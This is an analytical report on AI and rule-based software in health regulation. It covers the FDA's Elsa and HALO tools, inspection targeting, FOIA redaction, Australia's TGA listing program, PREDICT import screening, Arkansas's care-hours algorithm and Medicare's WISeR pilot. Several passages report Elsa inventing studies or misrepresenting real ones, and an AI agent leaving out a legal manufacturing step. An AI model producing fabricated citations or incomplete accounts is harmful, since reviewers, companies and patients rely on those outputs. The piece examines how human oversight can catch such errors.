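Audits, in which a second team redoes a random sample of drafts from the original data, can estimate how often the AI is wrong and how often reviewers introduce errors into correct work. If an audit of 30 drafts finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below the break-even point of 1.6%, the auditors would have to check about 180 drafts without finding an error. In the 2026 meta-analysis, AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction with very little human involvement. The researchers audited 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check,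 and they call for larger independent audits.

An agency can measure how many errors a reviewer catches by planting some in the AI's output. Airport security staff see images of weapons that aren't in the bag, and an agency could similarly plant a wrong dose or a study that doesn't exist. If a reviewer finds 30 of 50 planted errors, her catch rate is probably between about 46% and 74%, which puts the break-even rate between 1.3% and 2.1%. Regular planted errors might also keep her attentive when real ones are rare. They have to resemble the model's real mistakes, or she will learn to spot only the planted ones. Someone also has to make sure every planted error is removed from the file before the agency acts on it.

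## How the US Food and Drug Administration uses AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lost thousands of employees in the spring of 2025 and gave its remaining staff an LLM weeks later. The agency is probably the best-documented example of a health regulator working with AI. Most of the evidence comes from press releases, conference talks and employees' accounts to reporters, so more is known about the tools than about the decisions.

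### Fewer people and more software

In March 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced plans to lay off 3,500 people at the FDA (McKay 2025, *FDA's AI Launch Raises Training And Accuracy Concerns*). About that many lost their jobs in April, and the agency began rehiring some in May (Athni 2026, *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*). On 8 May the FDA announced its first AI-assisted scientific review. An official in its drug centre said he could now do in minutes what used to take three days. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, noted in *FDA plans to roll out AI agency-wide for reviews* that the agency didn't specify which products or tasks this pilot had involved.

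The FDA launched its LLM tool, Elsa, on 2 June. Elsa first ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. The agency said it was already using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical trial plans and identify high-priority inspection targets. In December the agency gave all employees AI agents for longer tasks, including reviews of new products, inspections and compliance work.

On 6 May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0 and HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data sources. The agency had by then moved Elsa from Claude to Google's Gemini. Employees had previously uploaded the documents they wanted Elsa to read. Once Elsa is connected to HALO, it can search the agency's own files. Jeremy Walsh, then the chief AI officer, expected Elsa to become the main way to access those files.

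Several of the people behind these changes soon left. Commissioner Marty Makary resigned that month, and Walsh and the acting chief information officer had left by July, according to BioPharma Dive. Tala Fakhouri, who used to work on AI policy at the FDA, said it was unclear who now led AI efforts across the agency. In September the health department gave Jared Seehafer a new post overseeing AI and technology, Boston 25 News reports in *FDA fills four senior roles*.

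Makary still has no permanent successor. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, resigned effective 4 December 2026, according to Bascom and Cooper (2026) in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*. Sara Brenner, a former deputy commissioner, is now acting commissioner, as CBS News reports in *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*.

The agency is also still short of staff. Employees told ABC News that its workforce had shrunk by 20% during the president's second term, according to The Pulse of NH's *Trump picks White House aide Dr. Heidi Overton for top FDA job*. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency had more than 1,000 open positions in November 2026. Makary had said in April that savings of at least $120 million a year would help pay for rehiring up to 3,000 scientists, according to The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring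 for clinical trials*. Divided among 3,000 scientists, $120 million is $40,000 a year each, well short of a salary.

### How many people use it

Walsh gave most of the adoption figures in interviews and talks that The Decoder and RAPS reported. Kennedy gave another to a congressional committee, according to *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

| When | Figure | Who gave it |
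|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About 1% of staff regularly used generative AI | Walsh, looking back in April 2026 |
| June 2025 | About 6,000 employees used Elsa each week | Walsh |
| December 2025 | More than 70% of staff used Elsa | The FDA, from internal data |
| April 2026 | More than 80% of staff regularly used generative AI | Walsh |
| April 2026 | More than 90% of reviewers used AI tools | Kennedy |

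Adoption grew fast, but these figures measure different things. Early in June 2025, the president of a union chapter covering 9,000 FDA workers said that Elsa wasn't yet widely used and that many workers had only just begun training. Later that month, Walsh counted 6,000 weekly users. Both could be right if many people had tried Elsa but few relied on it.

None of the figures shows what people use AI for. Someone who asks Elsa to summarise a meeting is counted the same as someone who asks it whether a trial is sound. Makary had predicted that Elsa would revolutionise approvals, but in July 2025 he said most staff used it for its "organization abilities", such as finding studies and summarising meetings, according to NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*.

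The number of AI uses that the FDA reports rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025, according to a Bipartisan Policy Center study cited by BioPharma Dive. A weakness of this count is that it gives equal weight to a tool that sorts public comments and one that ranks factories by risk.

### In a product review

FDA staff used to spend about half their time gathering information from guidance documents, past decisions and company submissions, officials told a May 2026 conference described in the law firm Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026). Elsa, the agency's AI tool, now does part of this gathering. It summarises reports of side effects, compares drug labels, writes code for databases and can quickly compile a company's submission history, which may go back years. Reviewers have also piloted systems that scan thousands of pages for contradictions and for data that need an expert's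 attention, according to Hogan Lovells' *How FDA itself is using AI*.

Using AI to gather information could give FDA reviewers more time for judgement, even if there are fewer reviewers. Suppose a reviewer has 40 hours for a file and spends 20 gathering information and 20 judging it. If the agency loses a fifth of its reviewers and the workload stays the same, she has 32 hours per file, which leaves 12 for judgement. If AI then cuts the gathering to four hours, she has 28 hours for judgement, eight more than she had originally. But she also has to check what the AI gathered, and if that takes more than eight hours, she has less time for judgement than she had at the start.

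People still make the FDA's regulatory decisions. Hogan Lovells reports that officials said in May that AI makes no regulatory decisions today, though they would not rule it out for the future. *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that Elsa displays a disclaimer that human experts must make all regulatory decisions. Of the six steps of a drug approval, the FDA describes AI that gathers evidence, helps to analyse it and drafts text, but it has not described any AI that recommends approval or refusal. Its list of tasks for agents includes "review validation", which could mean that an AI checks a human's review or that it helps a human to check one.

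HALO may have changed the reviewer's position more than any new feature of Elsa. A reviewer who uploads five test reports knows which documents the AI is using, but when Elsa searches more than 40 combined sources for her, she sees only the documents it found and can't easily tell if it missed any. Athni warns that retrieval errors could now spread through a whole review.

HALO could also draw on one company's confidential information when answering a question about a rival's drug. The FDA is not allowed to use one company's application to inform its review of another's. Officials say that HALO keeps each centre's data separate and that they can trace which sources an answer used. But the drug centre holds applications from competing companies, so keeping the centres' data separate doesn't keep those companies' data apart. Someone would have to check an answer's sources to notice that it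 had used a rival's file.

Walsh told a conference in June 2025 that he wanted the FDA to move towards receiving, reviewing and approving applications in real time. A pilot announced in April 2026 sends the agency data directly from ongoing trials by AstraZeneca and Amgen, so regulators can see a patient's fever or a shrinking tumour as it happens. Walsh estimated that this could shorten trials by 20% to 40%. Reviewers could have months to get to know a drug before the company applies, but they could also face a stream of AI summaries with no fixed point at which to stop and consider the evidence as a whole.

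### Choosing which sites to inspect

In April 2026 the FDA began piloting one-day inspections of sites it considers low-risk, including food plants, makers of medical products and clinical research sites. By late April it had completed about 46. Investigators found nothing that required action in most of them, and extended some when they saw significant problems.

The FDA said it chooses sites for one-day assessments based on product type, past inspections and operations, and didn't mention AI. On the same day, Makary told a conference that "our AI is identifying" the low-risk facilities, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA rolls out 1-day assessment pilot in bid to refocus inspection resources*. In *One Day at a Time*, the lawyers Richardson and Snow (2026) point out that the agency hasn't disclosed which tool it uses, what data go into it or where the line falls between low and higher risk.

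Once on site, the investigator can examine anything relevant and decide whether to turn the visit into a longer inspection. It is less clear whether anyone reviews the AI's list of sites before she sets out. A site wrongly labeled "low-risk" can therefore keep that label if a one-day visit doesn't reveal the problem.

Makary argued that shorter visits increase safety across the population because investigators can reach more sites. That is plausible, but one-day visits are a good use of time only if they replace longer inspections of low-risk sites and leave enough days for riskier ones. Suppose 5% of the sites that the AI labels low-risk have a serious problem, and that a one-day visit finds 40% of these problems while a five-day inspection finds 80%. In 1,000 working days, investigators could find 20 problems through 1,000 one-day visits, or eight through 200 full inspections of similar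 sites. But 200 full inspections of riskier factories, where 20% have a serious problem, would find 32. The FDA says that one-day visits supplement standard inspections and don't replace them. But the 2025 cuts removed many of the support staff who arranged investigators' foreign travel, so there is pressure to make each trip cover more sites.

The good results so far are weak evidence that the AI chooses well. Most of the 46 sites might have passed because the AI was right, because most sites with a good record are safe anyway, or because investigators had too little time to find anything. The FDA could tell these explanations apart by fully inspecting a random sample of the sites the AI rates as low-risk.

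The FDA also plans to use data from the visits to improve its risk models. Richardson and Snow expect this to make the models smarter with every visit. But visits that miss problems could make the models worse, by teaching them that a faulty site is safe and making them more likely to recommend a short visit next time.

The FDA planned to run the pilot through the end of its fiscal year in September 2026 and to measure, among other things, how often visits escalate into longer inspections. That rate would show how often investigators reject the AI's label after seeing the site.

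AI plays little part in the inspection itself. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* that Steven Musser, a senior FDA food official, said an inspector would find it hard to take in the AI's information during an inspection. He sees more use for AI in finding odd patterns in imports, where the FDA has long used automated screening.

### Records requests and warning letters

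Anyone can ask the FDA for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency receives about 12,000 requests a year and has to remove trade secrets and personal details before it releases anything. AI now proposes these redactions, and officials say it is 98% accurate. Elsa also helps staff work out whether a company has publicly acknowledged an application, which affects what the agency may disclose. Tiffany Branch, who directs the FDA's management office, said that AI had made the work 85% more efficient.

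In November 2026 the health department merged its agencies' separate records programmes and described its own AI pilot. Human analysts review and approve every suggestion, according to a department fact sheet that MeriTalk quotes in *HHS Launches Searchable Records Portal, Tests AI for FOIA Reviews*. In one test the system went through 13,089 pages in about eight hours and made 148,813 redactions. At a minute per page, or roughly five seconds per redaction, an analyst would need about 218 hours, more than five working weeks, to approve them all. The hours analysts actually spent would show whether their review was a real check.

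The department reports an error rate below 5%, which is hard to interpret without knowing what it counts as an error. A 5% rate in the test would have meant about 55 faulty documents if errors were counted per document, or about 7,400 faulty redactions if they were counted per redaction. The type of error also matters, because an unnecessary redaction hides information from the public until someone appeals, while a trade secret left unredacted stays public permanently.

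FDA officials had said publicly that the agency doesn't use AI for enforcement or for communicating with outsiders. But Skadden reports that at the May conference they acknowledged using it in connection with warning letters about advertising and other promotional material. A warning letter tells a company that it has broken the rules and what the FDA may do about it. Branch said that AI has its own biases in this work, as human reviewers do, and that having a person in the lead reduces some of them.

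Officials sign warning letters by name, so a person clearly makes the final decision. But if AI picks out the advertisements or claims that look suspicious, it also affects which companies receive a letter. Officials who review the draft letters don't learn from them about the advertisements the software passed over.

### The promise that experts check everything

The FDA says that in Elsa "human subject matter experts verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". Nobody could fully do this, because a reviewer can compare an answer with the documents behind it but can't inspect the computation inside an LLM. The promise is also hard to reconcile with the time savings that the agency advertises. Makary quoted a reviewer who said that two or three days of work now took six minutes. Six minutes leaves little time for checking, and if the checking came afterward, the real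 saving was smaller.

CNN spoke to six current and former FDA staff about Elsa in July 2025. Three said it was helpful for work such as meeting notes, and three said it made up studies, according to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*. One said that anything "you don’t have time to double-check is unreliable". Makary said he hadn't heard those concerns, and the health department attributed them to disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025).

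A month earlier Walsh had told a conference that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when it works on documents, because the system forces it to cite them. He later clarified that it could hallucinate without a document library, and in July he said that Elsa was no different from other LLMs in this respect, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents*. Forced citations are a sensible defence against invented studies, but a weaker one against Elsa's other reported fault, misrepresenting real studies, because a false summary can still cite a real study.

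Al-Faruque reports that another reviewer had a better experience. The reviewer uploaded test reports, asked Elsa about them, checked the answers and found only two minor mistakes. The reviewer thought working from uploaded documents had helped.

These accounts establish that Elsa fabricated studies in mid-2025, but they come from a handful of anonymous employees and can't show how often it did so. They also concern a 2024 model that the agency has since replaced. The FDA has an automated system, REN Bench, for testing LLM output against its own data. Publishing the REN Bench results for each version of Elsa would be far more informative than the complaints or the denials.

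Musser described a different limitation in May 2026. He said AI might report that 100 papers find a substance dangerous and three find it safe, without considering the quality of the studies. If the three were large, careful trials and the 100 were small or repeated each other's mistakes, the count would be misleading. He added that the answer can change from one query to the next. Yet the agency also uses AI to help assess a substance's toxicity from published papers, where ignoring study quality would do the most harm.

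Musser's remark is too strong as a claim about all AI, because otto-SR's ratings of randomised trials closely matched human ratings. It may still accurately describe the FDA's tools or how its staff use them. A reviewer could ask the tool to assess each study's design before asking for a conclusion, and would then have specific judgements to check.

### What the FDA asks of drug makers

In October 2025, FDA investigators visited a small drug manufacturer in Livonia, Michigan, and found insects and filth. They also learned that the company had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records. The company had never shown that its manufacturing process worked reliably, which the law requires before a company distributes its drugs. The owner said she hadn't known about the requirement because the AI agent never told her.

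The FDA's warning letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2 April 2026) says that if the company resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. A drug company's quality unit approves or rejects its materials and products. Michael Davis, the head of the FDA's drug centre, later described this review as a duty on manufacturers generally and said that the reviewer must be an expert, according to National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026).

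Davis's addition is important because a signature would not have saved this company. The owner could have read and approved every document and still missed the main problem, which was that they left out a step she had never heard of. Only someone who knew the rules independently of the AI could have noticed the omission.

The FDA's duty for drug makers and its statements about itself are similar on paper:

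| | Drug makers | The FDA, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | An authorised expert in the quality unit | Experts on its staff |
| What they check | Any output or recommendation from an AI agent | All inputs, analytic processes and "output implementation" |
| When | Before anyone acts on it | Before publication or a regulatory decision |
| Who oversees the checking | The company, and FDA inspectors | The FDA, through an internal council |
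| If nobody checks | A violation, which can lead to seizure or an injunction | No stated consequence |

The FDA's promise is the broader of the two, but the agency mostly checks its own compliance, while a drug maker has to satisfy an outside inspector. An investigator can enter a factory and ask who cleared a procedure, but a drug company can't inspect the FDA to find out who verified a summary of its trial. Courts and Congress can demand answers, but usually only after a dispute has begun.

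Some of the difference is reasonable. An agency can't publish reviewers' working notes on confidential applications, and a company that knew exactly how the inspection model worked could learn to look safe. But the FDA could still publish error rates and how often staff correct the AI. National Law Review also notes that the FDA hasn't told manufacturers how much review is enough, or whether a more reliable tool needs less. The FDA could answer by describing the standard its own reviewers follow.

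Fakhouri thinks the agency is still not open enough about how it uses AI. She now works for Parexel, which helps drug makers with their submissions, so she has a commercial interest in knowing, though the public has a stronger reason to know. The FDA (2026) now has a web page about its use of "super intelligence", the term that a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI. Staff may use it in an "assistive capacity" in reviews, inspections and investigations, according to National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026). "Assistive capacity" could cover anything from correcting a reviewer's spelling to choosing which factories get a short inspection.

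### Do the reviewers have a meaningful role?

A reviewer has a meaningful role if she understands the case, is free to disagree with the AI, can change the outcome and is accountable for it. The public record is fairly clear on the power to change the outcome. Officials sign approvals and warning letters, and investigators can extend an inspection. Reviewers' power had limits even before the agency introduced its AI tool, Elsa, and the clearest example doesn't involve AI. In April 2025 Brenner, then the agency's second-in-command, directed vaccine officials to delay a widely expected decision on Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine, CBS News reports. The FDA approved the vaccine a month later with unusual restrictions.

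People can't use that power on cases that never reach them. For this part of the test, the FDA would have to publish how often the AI passes over a document, factory or advertisement that a person would have picked. It could measure this by having staff search a random sample of files without AI.

The official who signs an FDA decision is known and answers for it, but responsibility for the agency's AI tools is less clear. Since July 2025 the FDA has published letters explaining why it turned down certain drugs, but a company reading one can't tell whether a mistaken objection came from a reviewer or from Elsa. Susan Lee, a lawyer at Goodwin Procter, asked in 2025 how much human oversight a decision needs to count as the agency's rather than Elsa's. The question matters because the law requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions. The leaders who introduced Elsa were gone within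 about a year of its launch. Seehafer's new post may fix the lack of clear responsibility if it makes him answer for the tools' errors as well as their adoption. A public list naming the person responsible for each tool, and the error rates that person has accepted, would make clear who answers for them.

Little is known about whether reviewers are free to disagree with the FDA's AI. The agency describes its AI agents as entirely optional, which is a real safeguard because a reviewer who distrusts them can do the work herself. That safeguard will weaken if Elsa becomes the main way to reach the agency's data, as Walsh intended. Reviewers also need time to disagree. FedScoop reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an IT official at the Agriculture Department said in October 2026 that cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable". He was talking about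 IT work at a different department, but the FDA has lost staff too. To show whether its reviewers are free to disagree, the FDA would have to publish the hours they spend on each application before and after AI, how often they depart from its output, and whether doing so means extra paperwork.

The public record has the least information on whether reviewers understand the drafts they sign. Usage figures can't show whether a reviewer could name a finding that would have reversed a draft's conclusion. Planting errors in drafts, as in the experiments on checking, would measure this understanding directly. The FDA may already have simpler evidence. Officials say its system keeps an audit trail of the sources behind each answer. If the system also records which sources reviewers opened before signing, the agency could calculate how often they looked at the evidence themselves.

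## Health programmes where software decides or nearly decides

For years, FDA software has been letting imported goods into the United States without anyone reviewing the shipment. The software applies rules that people wrote, which officials don't usually count as AI, so this can be consistent with the FDA's statement that AI makes none of its regulatory decisions.

Fixed-rule software checks written conditions, so anyone with the rules could work out the same answer by hand. A learned model, such as an LLM, learns patterns from examples, and nobody can list its rules. Health authorities let fixed-rule software make decisions long before LLMs existed. Its record is the best evidence of which decisions they are willing to hand over to software and what happens to the people affected.

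### Australia: a program that lists medicines

Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) regulates medicines under a law that allows computer programs to make decisions. Section 7C of the *Therapeutic Goods Act 1989* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) is headed "Secretary may arrange for use of computer programs to make decisions". The Secretary is the civil servant who heads the health department. In practice, a senior official signs a one-page instrument naming a program and the decisions it may make.

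TGA's *Instrument under the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989* (2016) allows the agency's online application system, TGA Business Services, to decide applications to list medicines and certain kits. An instrument on medicine listings replaced an arrangement from February 2011, so a program has been able to decide medicine listings for at least 15 years.

"Listing" is the route for low-risk products such as vitamins and herbal remedies. The company picks ingredients from a permitted list and certifies that it holds evidence for its claims. The program checks the application, and if it passes, the product goes on the national register. The program can handle listings because the law has already removed most of the need for judgement. For new prescription drugs, people evaluate the evidence.

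Officials have since given software other small powers. One instrument lets the program vary existing register entries, and TGA's *Section 7C instruments* includes arrangements from 2023 for releasing information about side effects. A July 2018 instrument lets the program cancel a product's registration or listing, but only under paragraph 30(1)(c) of the Act, which applies when the product's owner has asked for the cancellation.

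The heading of section 7C does not limit it to decisions in applicants' favour. A parallel power in the *National Health Act 1953*, as published by AustLII, covers "any purposes for which the Minister may or must take administrative action" under one part of that law. So the limits on what the TGA's software decides come mainly from the officials who write the instruments, which puts those officials in command, in the terms used earlier, with nobody in the loop.

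A company can ask the health minister to reconsider a TGA decision if it is one of the "initial decisions" that section 60 of the Act makes reviewable, according to Legal 500, a guide for lawyers. This helps a company whose application fails, but it doesn't help with a product that the program should have rejected, because the company won't complain and its customers don't know that no one assessed the evidence. The regulator has to find that mistake itself by checking products after they go on sale and cancelling the ones that break the rules.

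### Imports: releasing a shipment unseen

The FDA's import system, PREDICT (Predictive Risk-Based Evaluation for Dynamic Import Compliance Tracking), handles far more cases than the Australian program. Registrar Corp, a company that helps importers with FDA rules, puts the number of shipments at more than 45 million a year.

HHS's *Predictive Risk-Based Evaluation for Dynamic Import Compliance Tracking*, a privacy assessment by the US health department, describes PREDICT as a rules engine. It works through each shipment product by product:

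1. The importer sends the details electronically.
2. PREDICT applies its rules and gives the product a risk score. Slides hosted by NAPPO, a plant protection organisation, list the inputs, which include test results from earlier shipments and inspections of the factory.
3. It converts the score into a percentile and compares that with a threshold, which depends on the type of import.
4. Below the threshold, it can release the product with no further review.
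5. Above the threshold, the product goes to a reviewer, who can ask for documents, order an examination or let it through.

FDA's *Entry Review* explains that people also review entries with missing information, products under an import alert, and products the FDA has selected for sampling. The software can therefore clear a shipment by itself, but it has to refer the case to a person for a shipment to be stopped. An FDA description of the software says that the officer decides whether to agree with the software's recommendation.

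The threshold matters more than any single decision to release a product. If PREDICT ranks each product against other recent ones and the FDA sets the threshold at the 80th percentile, a person reviews about a fifth of products, even in a month when imports are unusually safe or dangerous. Moving the threshold to the 90th percentile would halve the reviewers' work and release millions more products without human review. Whoever sets the threshold is making a policy decision about how much risk the public should bear, and is probably influenced by how many reviewers are available.

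The volume of imports explains why the FDA accepts this. *High-Risk Drug Imports To Be Delayed, FDA PREDICTs*, a 2009 article in the trade publication Pink Sheet, reported that the system should speed entry for about 80% of products. If the software released 80% of 45 million shipments a year and a reviewer spent five minutes on each of the rest, the reviews would take 750,000 hours a year, or about 430 full-time staff. Reviewing every shipment would take more than 2,100 staff, and most of them would spend their time approving harmless goods.

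Evidence that PREDICT picks the right shipments is thin for a system this important. In Pink Sheet's *FDA’s PREDICT Import Screening System Working As Predicted*, an FDA official said after PREDICT's first full year that it did "exactly as it was designed to do", but he was assessing his own agency's system. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded in a 2016 audit of food imports that the tool had improved screening and could be improved further. Fixed rules are easy to read, but someone still has to test whether they work, and the FDA description lists a "lack of assessment of rules" among the system's constraints, along with the difficulty of simulating real import data.

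As with its one-day inspections, the FDA could find out how many unsafe shipments the software releases by examining a random sample of those it rates as low-risk. Even one unsafe shipment per 1,000 would mean 36,000 a year among 36 million releases. The FDA can recall a product after it enters the country, but only once somebody discovers the problem.

A learned model might find problems that the rules miss. In 2019 the FDA began testing machine learning for screening imported seafood, and FDA's *Import Screening Pilot Unleashes the Power of Data and Leverages Artificial Intelligence* describes the main attraction as the ability to find patterns that neither people nor the existing rules can detect. A learned model would also make errors harder to correct. An official who finds a bad rule can rewrite it for all later shipments, but the agency would have to retrain a learned model and then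 check that it hadn't become worse at something else.

### Arkansas: a formula that cut people's care

Arkansas's ARChoices programme pays for help at home with things like dressing and bathing, so that elderly and disabled people don't have to move into institutions. It is part of Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, which states run under federal rules. Nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person needed. On 1 January 2016, the state's Department of Human Services handed that decision to a fixed-rule algorithm.

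A nurse still visited and filled in an assessment. The algorithm then used the answers to sort the person into one of a fixed set of "Resource Utilization Groups", which determined their hours of care. People whose condition hadn't changed lost a large part of their care. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurse who assessed her could not tell her why. The plaintiffs in one lawsuit alleged that the switch had cut their hours by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

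The state defended the algorithm as fairer. IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* quotes a spokesperson who called the new assessment "much more objective". Officials also said that many people had gained hours. Recipients replied that nobody had shown that the nurses were biased, and that the state couldn't produce data on how many people had gained or lost hours.

It took litigation to find out how the formula treated people. One version of the software mistakenly left out problems related to diabetes, and an error in how it coded cerebral palsy gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. Somebody had written down every step the software followed, so a nurse with the rules could have recalculated a patient's hours. But neither the nurses who told patients their hours nor the patients themselves had the rules.

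The courts required less than the plaintiffs' victories might suggest:

- In 2016 a federal judge, D. Price Marshall, ruled that the department hadn't given adequate notice of the change in how it set hours, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016).
- In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in favour of the plaintiffs in a separate state case.
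- In May 2018 a state judge, Wendell Griffen, ordered the department to stop using the algorithm, which by then covered about 8,000 people, because it had failed to give proper public notice before adopting it (Associated Press (2018) reported the ruling).

None of these rulings required a person to set the hours or the state to show that the formula was accurate. Griffen's order applied only until the department had properly adopted a rule. The department quickly issued an emergency rule and kept using the formula. Griffen held the department in contempt, as Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*, but the state's Supreme Court overturned the finding five to two. The court ruled that the emergency rule satisfied the order, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

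Arkansas could not simply have returned the decision to nurses. During the dispute, an official at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, told the state that it "may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours". In the same email, quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*, the official said that CMS had approved no alternative to the algorithm and wouldn't approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". CMS wanted consistency, and on that view nurses' use of their own judgement was a problem.

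A later lawsuit over cuts in the same programme was settled after some participants had spent years in dispute over help they needed daily. The department agreed to pay $460,000 and to change its procedures so that it wouldn't improperly cut people's benefits, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

### Medicare: a clinician for every refusal

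CMS also runs Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, and there it has taken almost the opposite position on professional judgement. In January 2026 it began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a six-year experiment in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to check whether certain treatments meet Medicare's rules, but only a clinician can refuse coverage.

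Traditional Medicare had mostly paid claims without checking them first. Fewer than 1% got a manual review, according to an earlier audit cited in GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). Paying automatically can be expensive. Medicare's average spending on skin substitutes, which doctors use on wounds that won't heal, rose from about $2,300 per service in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Total spending on them that year was $10.3 billion, according to figures from the research organisation KFF in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. WISeR covers skin substitutes and other services, including steroid injections for back pain, some nerve stimulators and a type of knee surgery.

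A doctor in one of the six states can request prior authorisation, meaning approval before the treatment. If she doesn't, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) allows the companies to let technology approve a request by itself, but requires a human clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with another clinician. She can also treat the patient anyway, submit the claim and appeal when Medicare denies it, but somebody has to cover the cost in the meantime.

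Unlike PREDICT, WISeR doesn't run on one set of published rules. An executive at one of the participating companies told Bloomberg Government that each company uses its own proprietary algorithm (*Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics*). CMS allows anything from machine learning to ordinary decision logic, so some of these systems may combine fixed rules with learned models, but patients and doctors can't tell which ones do.

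GAO concluded that CMS should have sent its notice creating WISeR to Congress before the notice took effect, partly because it "effectively transfers decision-making authority". Regional contractors used to decide the claims WISeR covers. They still formally approve or deny them, but they now have to follow the WISeR company's determination. GAO treated that as a change of decision maker, even though the regional contractor's name stays on the denial. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance and didn't change anyone's rights.

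### Paid for refusals that stand

CMS pays each WISeR company a share of the money that Medicare saves. A refusal counts towards the savings unless the doctor later gets the request approved or wins an appeal. CMS multiplies the number of these refusals by the average past payment for the service, then subtracts a percentage for claims that the old contractors would have refused anyway.

Suppose Medicare has paid $5,000 on average for a procedure, the old contractors refused 3% of claims, and the company's share is 20%. Each refusal that stands earns the company 5,000 × 0.97 × 0.20, or $970, while an approval earns it nothing. If an appeal succeeds, CMS takes the $970 back, leaving the company no worse off than if it had approved the request. Even if doctors get half of all refusals reversed, the average refusal earns the company $485.

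CMS says this won't encourage refusals. According to DLA Piper (2026), the agency believes companies have an incentive to get the determination right the first time, and it can cut payments to companies that perform badly or remove them from the programme. But the payment cuts may be too small to matter much. A low quality score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%, according to records released by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for them. In the example, the worst score would lower the value of a refusal from $970 to $873. Removal is a much stronger threat, if companies believe CMS would carry it out.

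CMS's own actuary seems to have shared the concern. The records include a warning that companies keeping up to 25% of the savings had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, an advocacy newsletter that wants the programme ended.

The payment rule affects the clinician as well as the software, because her employer earns money when she agrees with a proposed refusal and nothing when she rejects it. She can change the outcome but may not feel free to do so. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that critics of the programme also expect automation bias. Knowing how often clinicians reject the software's proposed refusals would help to settle this, but that figure isn't on CMS's list of data that companies may have to report. The list includes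 approvals, refusals, response times and resubmissions.

In Texas, about 62% of requests are approved on first submission and 84% after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. So of every 38 requests not approved at first, 22 (58%) are eventually approved. This suggests that the reviewing physicians do more than confirm the initial decision. But some of those requests may have been approved only because the requesting doctor sent in a missing document, which would have required little judgement from the reviewer.

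### The first year of WISeR

Use of the targeted treatments fell quickly. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett used a large set of patient records to compare the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first half of 2026, steroid injections for back pain fell by 15.0% and the other covered services by 19.5%, relative to the other states, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Services that didn't need approval showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the drop. Neprash said they couldn't yet tell whether the care patients didn't get was wasteful or necessary.

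Some of the fall probably came from doctors who never asked for approval. A doctor who expects weeks of paperwork may offer a different treatment, so there is no refusal for a clinician to review.

Delay can have the same effect as refusal. The companies were supposed to answer within three days. In February CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, citing the agency's letters). Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. The records that EFF released include one request that went unanswered for 83 days. In Ohio, staff at medical practices described patients crying in pain while they waited. The rule that a clinician must review every refusal doesn't protect patients who are still waiting, because they haven't been refused.

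Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said its problems were technical and hadn't affected clinical review. Hanson points out that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

About a month before the launch, Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, warned CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. "Auto-affirming is the only path available", it wrote, because CMS had decided not to delay. The unfinished system could lawfully approve every request but couldn't refuse any, since each refusal needs a clinician. Automatic approval favoured patients, though it would have saved Medicare nothing.

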